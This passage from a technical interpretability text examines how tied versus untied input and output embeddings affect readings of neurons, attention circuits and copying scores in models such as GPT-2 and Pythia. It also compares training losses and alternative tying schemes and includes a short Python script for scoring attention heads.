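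The same work includes the template lens, which doesn't use the unembedding. It builds a template for each word by averaging the hidden states just before the model would produce that word, subtracting the average for other words, and correcting for correlations between coordinates. One could build a second set of templates from positions where the word is the input. Comparing a hidden state with both sets would give separate input and output readings even in a tied model, since neither set comes from the shared matrix. The contexts would have to vary enough that the input templates don't also capture what usually comes next.

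## Reading attention heads and neurons as tokens

Multiplying a model's weights by W_E or W_U also gives lists of tokens. Weights don't belong to any particular text, so there are no surrounding words to show whether a listed token is an input or a prediction. You can only judge this from whether the component reads or writes the vector and how early or late the component is in the model.

### Choosing the matrix

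The right comparison for what a component reads early in the model is W_E, or the effective embedding once the first MLP has acted. The right matrix for scoring what a component writes for the output is W_U. A vector that carries information between two middle layers may match neither matrix.

In this table, w_in is a neuron's input weights as a column, w_out is its output weights as a row, and F holds the effective embeddings, with one row per token.

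| Weights | Product | What the product shows |
|---|---|---|
| Input of a first-layer neuron | W_E w_in | Which current tokens activate the neuron |
| Input of a neuron in a later layer | F w_in | The same, approximately |
| Input of a late neuron that responds to predictions | W_U^T w_in | Which predicted tokens activate the neuron |
| Output of a neuron | w_out W_U | Which next tokens the neuron promotes directly |
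| QK circuit | W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T | Which tokens attend to which |
| OV circuit | W_E W_V W_O W_U | Which next tokens the head promotes when it attends to each token |

For heads after the first layer, F should replace W_E in the last two rows. In a tied model, the first and third rows give the same list, although they are used to answer different questions.

Each product must also include the gain of the normalisation that the vector passes through, which is the one just before the block on the input side and the final one on the output side.

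For information that passes between two components, you can multiply the weights of one by the weights of the other and leave tokens out. For two neurons, this is the dot product of the first one's output weights with the second one's input weights. Elhage and colleagues use a similar measure for two attention heads. If M₁ is the OV matrix of the earlier head and W_QK is W_Q W_K^T for the later one, then

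composition through the keys = ‖W_QK M₁^T‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖M₁‖)

Elhage and colleagues subtract from their composition measure the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. In a two-layer model, they found that one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, feeds the keys of the second layer's induction heads. Scoring that head's output with W_U could miss its function, because a later head uses the output. The composition measure contains neither W_E nor W_U, so it is calculated the same way in tied and untied models. They later corrected their composition diagram, which a software bug had affected.

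### Reading a neuron

In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick compares the input and output weights of every neuron in GPT-2 small with the vocabulary. One neuron in the eleventh layer has input weights close to "baseball" and output weights close to "player", and one in the first layer similarly links "pop" to "balloon". Many neurons have input weights that match groups of related words, especially in the first layer, but far fewer have readable output weights. One likely reason is that first-layer neurons read the embeddings almost directly, while most neurons produce output that is partly for later layers to use.

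The closest tokens to a vector are often all very common or all very rare, and McCormick hides such lists as probable noise. This may also hide neurons that respond to commas or to "the". McCormick doubts whether the method can work for untied models. It should work if input weights are compared with W_E and output weights with W_U, although nobody has shown that the lists would be equally clear.

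A neuron in GPT-2 large that promotes " an" is a well-studied example of an output-side reading. Researchers found it in an informal project, using a prompt about an apple after which the model gave " an" a probability of 64 per cent. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model preferred " a". They then ran the lemon prompt again, but set the neuron, which is in the 32nd of the model's 36 layers, to its value from the apple prompt. This restored 50 per cent of the original difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Doing the same with the whole MLP in that layer restored 49 per cent.

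Leaving out the final gain and mean subtraction, a neuron with activation n adds

n (w_out · u_b) / σ

to the logit of token b, where u_b is the token's unembedding column and σ is the final divisor. For this neuron, w_out · u_b is far higher for " an" than for most other tokens, with " An", "An" and "an" also scoring high. The researchers confirmed the reading on about 10 million tokens of text. As the neuron's activation rose, " an" was the model's top prediction more often, and at the highest activations it always was.

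A neuron's output weights can match more than one token. Another neuron matched both " though" and " however", so its activation was a poor guide to whether the model would predict " though". The dot product alone also isn't enough to rank neurons by importance, since a neuron with smaller output weights may activate more strongly.

The input weights of the " an" neuron also match " an", though less closely. One of the researchers suggested that the neuron partly boosts an existing prediction of " an". In a tied model, the match could instead mean that the neuron responds when " an" is the current token. An untied model would have a separate list of tokens for each possibility, W_U^T w_in for an existing prediction and W_E w_in for the current token.

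This neuron is more likely to be triggered by an existing prediction of " an" than by " an" as the input. It is in a late layer, and in the texts that activate it most, it is active at tokens just before " an". A direct test would compare its activation where " an" is the input with its activation where " an" comes next. If it were also active where " an" is the input, it would push the model towards repeating " an".

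### One matrix for every weight

In GPT-2, a single matrix can serve for all these readings. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, build a general method on this. They start from a matrix R that satisfies W_U R = I, where I is the d by d identity. For any hidden state x and input weights w_in,

x w_in = (x W_U)(R w_in)

The first factor is the logit-lens reading of the hidden state, leaving out normalisation. The second gives the neuron's weight for each token in that reading. The same step works for attention:

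| Weights | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron input | R w_in | W_U^T w_in |
| Neuron output | w_out W_U | w_out W_U |
| QK circuit | R W_Q W_K^T R^T | W_U^T W_Q W_K^T W_U |
| OV circuit | R W_V W_O W_U | W_U^T W_V W_O W_U |

Dar and colleagues also project single columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V as if they were neuron inputs, and single rows of W_O as if they were neuron outputs.

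The pseudo-inverse of W_U would be an exact choice for R if every entry of a projection were kept, but they use the transpose because people read only the top of a token list. To compare the two, they drew 300 random vectors and computed the dot product of each pair in vocabulary space, keeping only the 1,000 largest entries of each projection. On average, the similarity between the dot product computed from these entries and the true one was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse.

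The advantage reverses when the lists are much longer. The smallest GPT-2 behaved like GPT-2 medium, but in GPT-2 large the pseudo-inverse was erratic and usually better. For real hidden states, the two methods did about equally well on short lists. Dar and colleagues still recommend the transpose because it is more predictable. Their test measures how well a short list preserves a dot product, so it doesn't contradict the three-token example, in which the pseudo-inverse was better at identifying an input.

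The identity with R holds for any W_U of full rank, so it doesn't require tying. But Dar and colleagues also justify the transpose by treating each neuron as a detector and measuring its response to every input embedding. They note that the input and output embeddings are the same in GPT-2. In an untied model, the identity gives W_U^T w_in, which suits a late neuron that reads predictions, while the detector argument gives W_E w_in, which suits a first-layer neuron.

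Their experiments don't show which would work better in an untied model, because all the models they used are tied. They studied mainly GPT-2 medium, with examples from GPT-2 base and large, and used BERT to match layers between separately trained models.

The evidence that the projections describe what GPT-2 does is also partly circular. On 60 film reviews, the top 100 tokens of the most active weights overlapped more with those of the hidden state at the same position than with those of a random hidden state. Some overlap is inevitable, because a neuron activates strongly when its input weights resemble the hidden state, and its output weights become part of the next hidden state.

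A neuron's input and output lists also overlap more than those of random pairs. In about 5 per cent of GPT-2 medium's neurons, the two top-100 lists overlap by at least 15 per cent, often around a topic such as months. With a shared matrix, this could mean that the neuron responds to one month and predicts another, or that it strengthens an existing prediction of a month.

### Reading the QK and OV circuits

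The QK circuit gives the attention score between two positions, before the softmax. Both positions are normally described by their input tokens, so the formula uses W_E but not W_U, and tying doesn't change it. For a first-layer head, W_E is exactly the right matrix to use, apart from the effects of normalisation and position. Each row of the resulting matrix contains the scores for one attending token. Elhage and colleagues warn that scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the softmax is applied to each row separately.

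The query side of a late head may read a prediction instead. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small attends to earlier tokens that the model is about to predict, so W_U is the right matrix for its query side and the effective embedding is right for its key side. Ferrando and colleagues report that the entries for matching tokens rank high in the resulting table. Using W_E on the query side by mistake would give the same table in GPT-2 but a different one in an untied model, where the head's function could be missed.

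Some attention patterns don't match tokens. McCormick multiplied the vector for "home" by the QK matrix of a first-layer head to get the vector that a later token would have to resemble to attend to "home". The closest matches were "pitchers", "baseball" and other baseball terms. The same calculation for "baseball" in a tenth-layer head gave an unreadable list, though the head's attention to that word looked sensible. The head may rely on information that earlier layers wrote in directions unrelated to any token.

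For the OV circuit, Dar and colleagues list the largest entries for a hand-picked selection of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads. One head links "On" to " behalf", an ordinary bigram. Another, whose list omits pairs of identical tokens, links "Marsh" to "Marshall" and "Marshall" to "Marsh". A tied model would produce pairs in both orders if a head simply passed its input along, because W_E W_E^T is symmetric and gives similar tokens high scores. A list of related words therefore isn't enough to show that the head has learned a relation between them, though the pairs don't prove that it only passes its input along.

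Another approach breaks an OV matrix into pairs of singular vectors, one an input direction and the other an output direction. Ferrando and colleagues describe reading the output directions with W_U. To extend this to an untied model, you would read the matching input directions with W_E or F.

### Copying scores

A head copies when attending to a token raises that token's logit. The diagonal of W_E W_V W_O W_U, where W_V W_O is the head's OV matrix, gives this effect for each token. Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the full matrix instead. Each eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. The eigenvalues also capture looser kinds of copying, such as a head that raises the logits of other plurals when it attends to a plural word.

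One way to turn the eigenvalues λ_i into a single number is

copying score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score ranges from −1 to 1. The table has V rows and columns, but its nonzero eigenvalues equal those of the much smaller d by d matrix M W_U W_E, because AB and BA always have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

In a tied model, W_U W_E is W_E^T W_E, which is positive semidefinite. If a head passes its input along unchanged, M is the identity, so no eigenvalue is negative and the score is 1. The score is also 1 if M keeps some directions unchanged and removes the rest, provided something remains.

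In an untied model, passing the input along leaves W_U W_E, whose eigenvalues can have either sign. Their sum is the sum of e_a · u_a over all tokens, which is close to zero if each token's embedding and unembedding are nearly orthogonal. To copy, the head has to translate from the input side to the output side. One matrix that does this is

M = W_E^T W_U^T

It detects each token's embedding and writes that token's unembedding. Then M W_U W_E equals (W_U W_E)^T (W_U W_E), which is positive semidefinite, so the score is again 1.

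For a two-dimensional example, let "tick" have the embedding (1, 0) and "tock" (0, 1). The tied model uses the same vectors for output. The untied model exchanges them, so the unembedding of "tick" is (0, 1) and that of "tock" is (1, 0). One head passes its input along and the other swaps the two coordinates:

| Head | Model | Token promoted by attending to "tick" | Eigenvalues | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
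| Passes input along | Tied | tick | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Passes input along | Untied | tock | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Swaps coordinates | Tied | tock | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Swaps coordinates | Untied | tick | 1, 1 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of M alone help distinguish the two ways of copying. They are 1 and 1 for the head that passes its input along, and 1 and −1 for the head that swaps coordinates. If both M and the full circuit score high, the head may just be passing vectors along, but if only the full circuit does, the head is translating.

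In Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads show significant copying by the eigenvalue measure. Their models appear to be untied, so these heads must have learned to translate from the input embedding to the output embedding. Finding 10 copying heads in a tied model would be weaker evidence of learning.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token promotes itself. For example, a table with the rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit and raises the other's. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the eigenvalues as strong evidence rather than proof. Two other useful checks are the diagonal and the share of tokens that promote themselves more than any other token.

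In GPT-2, tying guarantees a high score for passing the input along only if the head reads W_E. Later heads mostly read the effective embedding F, and W_U F need not be positive semidefinite. So even in a tied model, a later head may have to translate its input in order to copy it.

### Name movers and successor heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* tests for copying with vectors taken after the first MLP. The test concerns three heads in GPT-2 small that find the right name in a sentence and promote it as the next word. For each name in a set of sentences, the researchers took the residual stream at that position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and applied the final normalisation and W_U. The copying score here is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens:

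| Heads | Score | Average head |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Above 95% | Below 20% |
| Negative name movers, with the sign of the OV matrix reversed | 98% | 12% |

The negative name movers attend to names and lower their logits, so reversing the sign makes them look like copying heads.

The residual stream in this test still contains the name's original embedding. In a tied model, that could help any head that copies its input pass the test. But an average head scores low, so tying alone isn't enough. The logit lens on the largest GPT-2 suggests that the input token is usually no longer ranked first after one layer. If GPT-2 small is similar, name movers probably translate. Repeating the test with the rows of W_E, and then with the first MLP's output alone, would show how much each contributes.

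In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) use the effective embedding to study heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They test the effective OV circuit, F M W_U, on numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months and letters. A head passes on a token if it gives the correct successor a higher logit than any other member of the same sequence, and it counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens. The test on each token is easier than ranking the successor first in the whole vocabulary, and the probability of passing by chance depends on the sequence, at 1 in 7 for days and 1 in 200 for numbers.

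Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2 (tied), Pythia (untied) and Llama 2. The models ranged from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and not every model had one (GPT-2 large did not). In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the next. It also contributed the most to the correct answer in all 64 numbered lists they collected from real text.

Tying can't easily produce a false positive here, because a head that only passed on the vector for "Monday" would tend to promote "Monday" in a tied model and so fail the test.

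To check that the head was computing the successor, Gould and colleagues applied a tuned lens to the output of the first MLP in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. The lens gave the correct successor less than 1 per cent of the time. It often gave bigrams instead, such as " time" after " first" and " morning" after " Sunday". Some of these may come from the lens itself, which can learn to predict bigrams.

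They infer that the first MLP writes to an input space, while W_U reads from an output space. To test this, they trained a linear map from the input space to the output space so that W_U would return the original token. It did so for 97.4 per cent of 1,000 held-out tokens. The effective embedding thus still identifies the token, but W_U can't decode it without the map. A single head can supply only part of such a map, because the rank of its OV matrix is much lower than d.

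A correct reading through a fitted map doesn't guarantee that the model can use the vector. Gould and colleagues combined the position of one token in its sequence with the sequence of another, such as building a vector for "Tuesday" from "February" and "Monday". Their fitted map read every held-out combination correctly, but the successor head gave the right next token for only 90 per cent of them. When they took positions from the Roman numerals for 1 to 12, which they had left out of training, the map failed only for I, V and X, which are also letters, but the head's accuracy fell to 12.5 per cent. The head must depend on parts of the vector that the map ignores.

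### Errors and their direction

The choice of matrix can bias a result in a predictable direction:

| Error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Scoring an early neuron's input weights with W_U in an untied model | Makes the neuron look less interpretable than it is |
| Taking a self-token reading as evidence of copying in a tied model | Overstates copying |
| Taking the lack of a self-token reading as evidence against moving token information in an untied model | Understates how much the head moves |
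| Comparing copying scores across tied and untied models without a baseline | Usually favours the tied model, but can go either way |

The first error matters most in comparisons. If a study uses W_U for every weight, it will read GPT-2's early neurons with the right matrix only because GPT-2 ties its embeddings, and it will read Pythia's with the wrong one. The study could then conclude that tied models have more interpretable neurons when only the quality of the readings differs. Even if the W_U list for an early neuron looks sensible, it may show tokens that are likely to follow the ones that activate the neuron, rather than the activating tokens.

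A self-token reading in a tied model may also be a side effect of a head copying a token's embedding to another position for a later layer to use. Projecting the head's output through W_U then gives that token, even if the model never predicts it. Removing only the head's direct contribution to the logits, while later layers still receive its output, would show whether the copying directly affects the prediction.

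A baseline for copying scores needs random heads of the same shape, combined with the model's own embeddings. Reversing the sign of a random OV matrix reverses the sign of its score, so the average is zero in both tied and untied models, but the spread can differ a great deal. If all the embeddings share a large offset, as in GPT-Neo 125M, one eigenvalue can outweigh the rest, and its sign is random. Random heads would then often score close to 1 or −1, and up to half of them could seem to copy. Centring the embeddings over all tokens removes most of this effect.

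This code prints each head's score in GPT-2, the score of its OV matrix alone, and the range for random heads:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).requires_grad_(False)
tr, H = model.transformer, model.config.n_head
E = model.get_input_embeddings().weight
U = model.get_output_embeddings().weight * tr.ln_f.weight
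U = U - U.mean(1, keepdim=True)        # the final mean subtraction
U = U - U.mean(0)                      # centres over tokens

def score(V, O, K):
    lam = torch.linalg.eigvals(O @ K @ V)
    return float(lam.real.sum() / lam.abs().sum())

for i, block in enumerate(tr.h):
    X = block.ln_1(E)                  # after layer 0, use effective embeddings
    K = U.T @ (X - X.mean(0))          # stands for W_U W_E
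    I = torch.eye(len(K))
    Vs = block.attn.c_attn.weight.chunk(3, dim=1)[2].chunk(H, dim=1)
    Os = block.attn.c_proj.weight.chunk(H, dim=0)
    rand = torch.tensor([score(torch.randn_like(Vs[0]),
                               torch.randn_like(Os[0]), K) for _ in range(200)])
    print(i, "random:", rand.quantile(0.025).item(), rand.quantile(0.975).item())
    for h in range(H):
        print("  head", h, score(Vs[h], Os[h], K), score(Vs[h], Os[h], I))
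```

A score above the random range shows that the head copies more than chance would explain. In a tied model, it doesn't show that the head has learned to translate, so the code also prints the score for the OV matrix alone. For layers after the first, running the code with both W_E and the effective embeddings would show whether the result depends on which vectors the head receives.

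## Deciding whether to tie a model that will be studied

Anyone who trains a small model for interpretability work can choose which of these ambiguities to accept. Tying saves parameters, and it seems to make little difference to the loss in models with up to a few hundred million parameters, so the choice can depend mainly on what the model is for.

### What tying saves

Tying removes one V by d matrix. Lopardo and colleagues count the saving for five sizes of Pythia:

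| Model | Parameters, untied | Parameters if tied | Saving | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70.4 million | 44.7 million | 25.8 million | 37% |
| Pythia-160M | 162.3 million | 123.7 million | 38.6 million | 24% |
| Pythia-410M | 405.3 million | 353.8 million | 51.5 million | 13% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,011.8 million | 908.8 million | 103.0 million | 10% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,775.2 million | 2,646.4 million | 128.8 million | 5% |

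Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the advantage of tying largely disappears above a billion parameters, but this depends on vocabulary size. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while *Leviathan* (Batley and Saha, 2026) uses one with 200,376. Its largest tied model has 1.2 billion parameters, and a second embedding matrix would add 410 million, so tying still saves about a quarter of the untied total.

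Untying a model with vocabulary size V and width d adds a second V × d embedding matrix. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, so this matrix has about as many parameters as V/(12d) layers. That is 5.5 layers for the smallest GPT-2, but only 1.3 for a toy model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256. Untying therefore adds relatively few parameters when the vocabulary is small.

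Tying saves memory but hardly any time, because the model still has to multiply every final vector by a matrix of the same size. *Onóna* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports 614,000 tokens per second for a tied model with 142 million parameters and 616,000 for its untied version. The tied model used 19.5 gigabytes of memory and the untied one used 20.3.

### The effect on loss

Press and Wolf's gains from tying came from recurrent networks, where tying seems to have reduced overfitting. Chung and colleagues compared tied and untied transformers in 2020, and Lopardo and colleagues reprint their results for two multilingual BERT-style models. The tied model had 177 million parameters. The untied one had 269 million during pre-training but dropped the extra 92 million before fine-tuning. On the multilingual benchmark XTREME, the untied model averaged 62.7 and the tied one 62.3. The untied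 model did better on three of the five tasks listed and 0.3 points worse on the other two. Its extra parameters during pre-training could account for a gain this small.

More recent comparisons use pairs of decoder-only models with the same layers and training text. The sizes below are for the tied versions. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g* (2026) is a blog post about a model the size of the smallest GPT-2.

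| Comparison | Tied loss | Untied loss | Untied minus tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 142M | 2.8735 | 2.8821 | +0.009 |
| Luo and colleagues, 330M | 2.6426 | 2.6457 | +0.003 |
| Batley and Saha, 400M | 2.784 | 2.801 | +0.017 |
| *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g*, 124M | 3.874 | 3.692 | −0.182 |

The differences between tied and untied models in Luo and colleagues' experiments are too small to favour either choice. Two training runs of the 142M tied model differed by 0.008, about as much as the tied and untied models did.

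In Batley and Saha's experiment, the untied model was 0.178 behind the tied one after 0.26 billion training tokens and 0.017 behind after 8.4 billion. They suggest that separate input and output tables for a 200,000-token vocabulary are hard to train in the time available. Longer training might have closed the gap, although it was narrowing more and more slowly.

The blog post reports the only large difference, but its tied run started badly, with an initial loss of about 460, compared with about 11 for a uniform guess. The shared matrix had kept PyTorch's default starting values for an embedding layer, which have a standard deviation of 1. An output layer of this width normally starts with values between −0.036 and 0.036.

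The post attributes the high initial loss to large logits, but large random logits would give a loss of only about 120. The direct path from input embedding to output probably explains the rest. Before training, the final vector consists mostly of the token's embedding and a position vector of similar length. The current token's logit is then close to 768/√2, or 543, before the layers' outputs reduce it, so the model starts almost certain that every token will repeat. Anyone training a tied model should give the shared matrix the small starting values of an output layer. The original GPT-2 is tied and reached a loss of 3.500 on the same test text, though probably after much longer training.

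The parameters that tying saves may be more useful in extra layers. Luo and colleagues added four layers to their 330M tied model, which took about as many parameters as untying it would have, and the loss fell by 0.017. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) summarises a similar result from Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Tying saved 17 per cent of the parameters in a 1.5-billion-parameter test model, and adding depth helped more than using the same number of parameters to untie the embeddings. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a later model that kept tied embeddings. However, extra layers also give interpretability researchers more to explain.

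Other training projects provide little evidence about tying. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) notes that much pretraining research reports few or no experiments on it. A project that competes to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible lists untying among its improvements, according to a copy of its notes on Ecosyste.ms, but gives only a combined speed-up for all of them.

Lopardo and colleagues recommend untying whenever the parameter budget allows it. For large models, their evidence is mainly developers' choices, the small gain that Chung and colleagues reported, and the tuned-lens results, which have other possible explanations. For small models, no comparison with a sound starting point shows that untying lowers the loss.

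### Which kind suits which question

An untied model is better for studying the direct path, bigrams, copying or the early layers. Its direct path can represent any table of rank up to d, and input-side readings are separate from output-side ones. Untying matters most in toy models, because a tied model with no layers can't represent ordinary bigram statistics, and one with a single layer may get stuck predicting token frequencies, as Makkuva and colleagues found on some two-token sequences.

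A short training run can leave the untied input matrix close to its random starting values, as in the early checkpoints of the untied OLMo-1B. Nearest-neighbour lists computed from that matrix may then be mostly noise. In Pythia-1B, the average cosine similarity with the starting values had fallen to 0.32 by the end of training. Saving the weights at step 0 makes it possible to check how far the matrix has moved.

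A tied model has only one table of token vectors to learn and interpret. It is also the right choice for testing whether a result from GPT-2 recurs, because GPT-2 is tied, and much of the published work on attention heads and neurons uses it. A drawback is that a tied model's token vectors may overlap more. *Representational Capacity* groups models by how far their embeddings are from nearly orthogonal, and almost all the models in the group with more overlap are tied. Tying can't be the only cause, because a few tied models have little overlap and some untied ones have a lot.

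Pythia is a useful choice among existing models because it has 154 saved checkpoints for each size, which let researchers follow its input and output embedding matrices through training. The two OLMo-1B models are the closest available pair for studying tying itself.

Several findings need a new check before anyone applies them to the other kind of model:

| Finding | Where it comes from | Check in the other kind |
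|---|---|---|
| The direct path mostly returns the current token | Tied GPT-2 | Measure the self-ranking rate |
| The direct path stores pairs such as "Barack Obama" | Untied toy models | Measure the antisymmetric share and the agreement with bigram counts |
| Removing the embedding after the first MLP does not raise the loss | Tied GPT-2 small | Repeat the removal |
| A high copying score means a head has learned to translate tokens | Untied toy models | Score the OV matrix alone and compare with random heads |
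| One matrix can turn every weight into tokens | Tied GPT-2 | Read early inputs with W_E and late ones with W_U |
| The input token in a logit-lens list suggests a predicted repeat | Untied models | Subtract the embedding's own contribution |

Other findings already hold for both tied and untied models. Researchers have found successor heads in GPT-2, which is tied, and Pythia, which is untied, and deleting the first layer ruins the predictions of both.

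### Pseudo-inverse tying

In an ordinary tied model, W_U is the transpose of W_E, but it doesn't undo W_E. *Rethinking Weight Tying* proposes a stricter method, pseudo-inverse tying, which keeps W_U W_E equal to the d by d identity throughout training. It has three steps:

1. Start with a V by d table, which can be a trained model's embedding matrix or random numbers. Factor it into ZH, where the columns of Z have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, and H is a d by d matrix. Keep Z, for which Z^T Z = I.
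2. Learn a d by d matrix T = L L^T, where L is lower-triangular with positive entries on its diagonal. A matrix of this form always has an inverse.
3. Set W_E = Z T⁻¹ and W_U = T Z^T.

The product is then

W_U W_E = T Z^T Z T⁻¹ = T T⁻¹ = I

Suppose that a vocabulary has three tokens, the width is 2, and T multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5:

| Token | Row of Z | Embedding | Unembedding |
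|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1.2) | (0, 0.3) |
| C | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1.6) | (0, 0.4) |

The embedding of B gives scores of 0 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.48 for C. Adding the three embeddings weighted by these scores gives (0, 0.6), which is B again, so the scores contain enough to recover the vector. But C has the highest score, so a list of top tokens can still put the wrong token first.

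The method also doesn't solve the bigram problem. T cancels in the direct path, leaving D = Z Z^T, so the symmetry and repetition limits still apply. By default, the method freezes Z after the first step, so training can't change D. A learned gain in the final normalisation comes between T⁻¹ and T and can stop them from cancelling, so a real model may have a little more freedom.

The paper compares pseudo-inverse tying with ordinary tying, both in further training of existing models and in training from scratch. These are the final training losses, leaving out two instruction-tuned models:

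| Model | Training | Ordinary tying | Pseudo-inverse tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4-350M | Continued | 3.482 | 2.760 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Continued | 3.526 | 3.336 |
| Cerebras-GPT 256M | Continued | 2.311 | 2.304 |
| Cerebras-GPT 590M | Continued | 3.523 | 3.714 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | Continued | 3.025 | 2.821 |
| Llama-like, 303M | From scratch | 2.875 | 3.915 |
| Llama-like, 613M | From scratch | 3.599 | 4.027 |
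| Llama-like, 1.2B | From scratch | 2.907 | 4.174 |

Pseudo-inverse tying also gave a lower loss in the instruction-tuned versions of Granite and Qwen3, so it did better in six of the seven continued runs, but it did worse in all three runs from scratch. The paper suggests that the constraint is too strict for a model that has not yet formed its token vectors. A simpler explanation is that Z is frozen, and in these runs it is a table of random numbers. At a width of 1,024, training can adjust only about 0.5 million numbers in T, compared with 33 million in an ordinary shared matrix.

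The results for continued training are also hard to trust. With ordinary tying, the 590M Cerebras model ended with a far higher loss than the 256M one, and the 613M Llama-like model did worse than the 303M one. Larger models normally do better on the same text, so some of the runs with ordinary tying may have gone wrong.

The paper also reports that the input and output vectors drift apart under ordinary tying. It measures this by factoring W_E and the transpose of W_U in the same way and comparing the results. In a tied model these two matrices are identical, so the difference should be exactly zero, but the reported values are nonzero. Either the baseline models were not fully tied or the measurement differs from its description.

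The paper argues that its method makes the logit lens more reliable, but its experiments measure loss, alignment and accuracy after fine-tuning. They do not measure the accuracy of lens readings or include an untied model. Pseudo-inverse tying is a way to study a consistent pair of matrices, but it has not yet been proven to improve interpretability.

### Other partial forms of tying

A simpler compromise would be to add a learned d by d matrix between the final vector and the shared table, which would remove both limits on the direct path. The closest test of this among these comparisons is a mixture of softmaxes that Luo and colleagues trained as a control. It passes the final vector through two learned maps, each followed by a non-linear function, scores both results with the shared table and mixes the two sets of probabilities. This raised the loss by 0.024 at 142 million parameters,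 but the mixing and the non-linear functions make it a poor test of a single linear map.

Luo and colleagues' design, onóna, uses two tables, A and B. The input embedding is their average. At the output, each table produces its own probabilities from the same final vector, and the model mixes them using a weight that depends only on the current token. Onóna had a lower loss than ordinary tying in 11 of 12 comparisons across several architectures and sizes. In separate control runs, it lowered the loss by 0.023 at 142M and 0.010 at 330M. But it trained about 30 per cent more slowly, and the 330M tied model with four extra layers did better.

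Onóna partly escapes the symmetry limit. Leaving out normalisation, the direct path to table A is

½(A + B) A^T = ½ A A^T + ½ B A^T

The second term need not be symmetric, so the table can represent word order. The path to B is biased toward exactly the opposite order, and the mixing weight can give one table more influence than the other, depending on the current token. But the final probabilities no longer come from a single softmax, so the logits don't split neatly into contributions from each layer, which makes the model awkward to study.

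Another option is to keep a separate output matrix and compute the input embeddings instead of storing them. Batley and Saha write each token's number as three digits in base 59, look up a learned vector for each digit, and pass the sum through learned smooth functions. At 400M parameters, this reached a loss of 2.724, compared with 2.784 for tying and 2.801 for full untying. It used 0.5 per cent more parameters than the tied model. Shravan computes each embedding from the token's bytes and their positions, then applies a learned projection. In three pairs of runs, this model's loss was on average 0.083 lower than that of a tied 124M model, with a few million more parameters.

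Both designs avoid the limits of tying with little overhead, but they make the input embeddings harder to interpret. In Shravan's model, the nearest neighbours of "run" include "rund" and "ron", because the model is designed to give similar spellings similar vectors. In Batley and Saha's model, tokens whose IDs share digits also share part of the calculation that produces their vectors, so two vectors may be similar because of how the tokenizer numbered the tokens.

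A model can also start with a shared matrix that is copied into two partway through training. D would be symmetric at the split, and only the remaining training could change it. The configuration file would list the model as untied even if the two matrices were still almost the same. Comparing each token's embedding with its unembedding would show how far they had moved apart.
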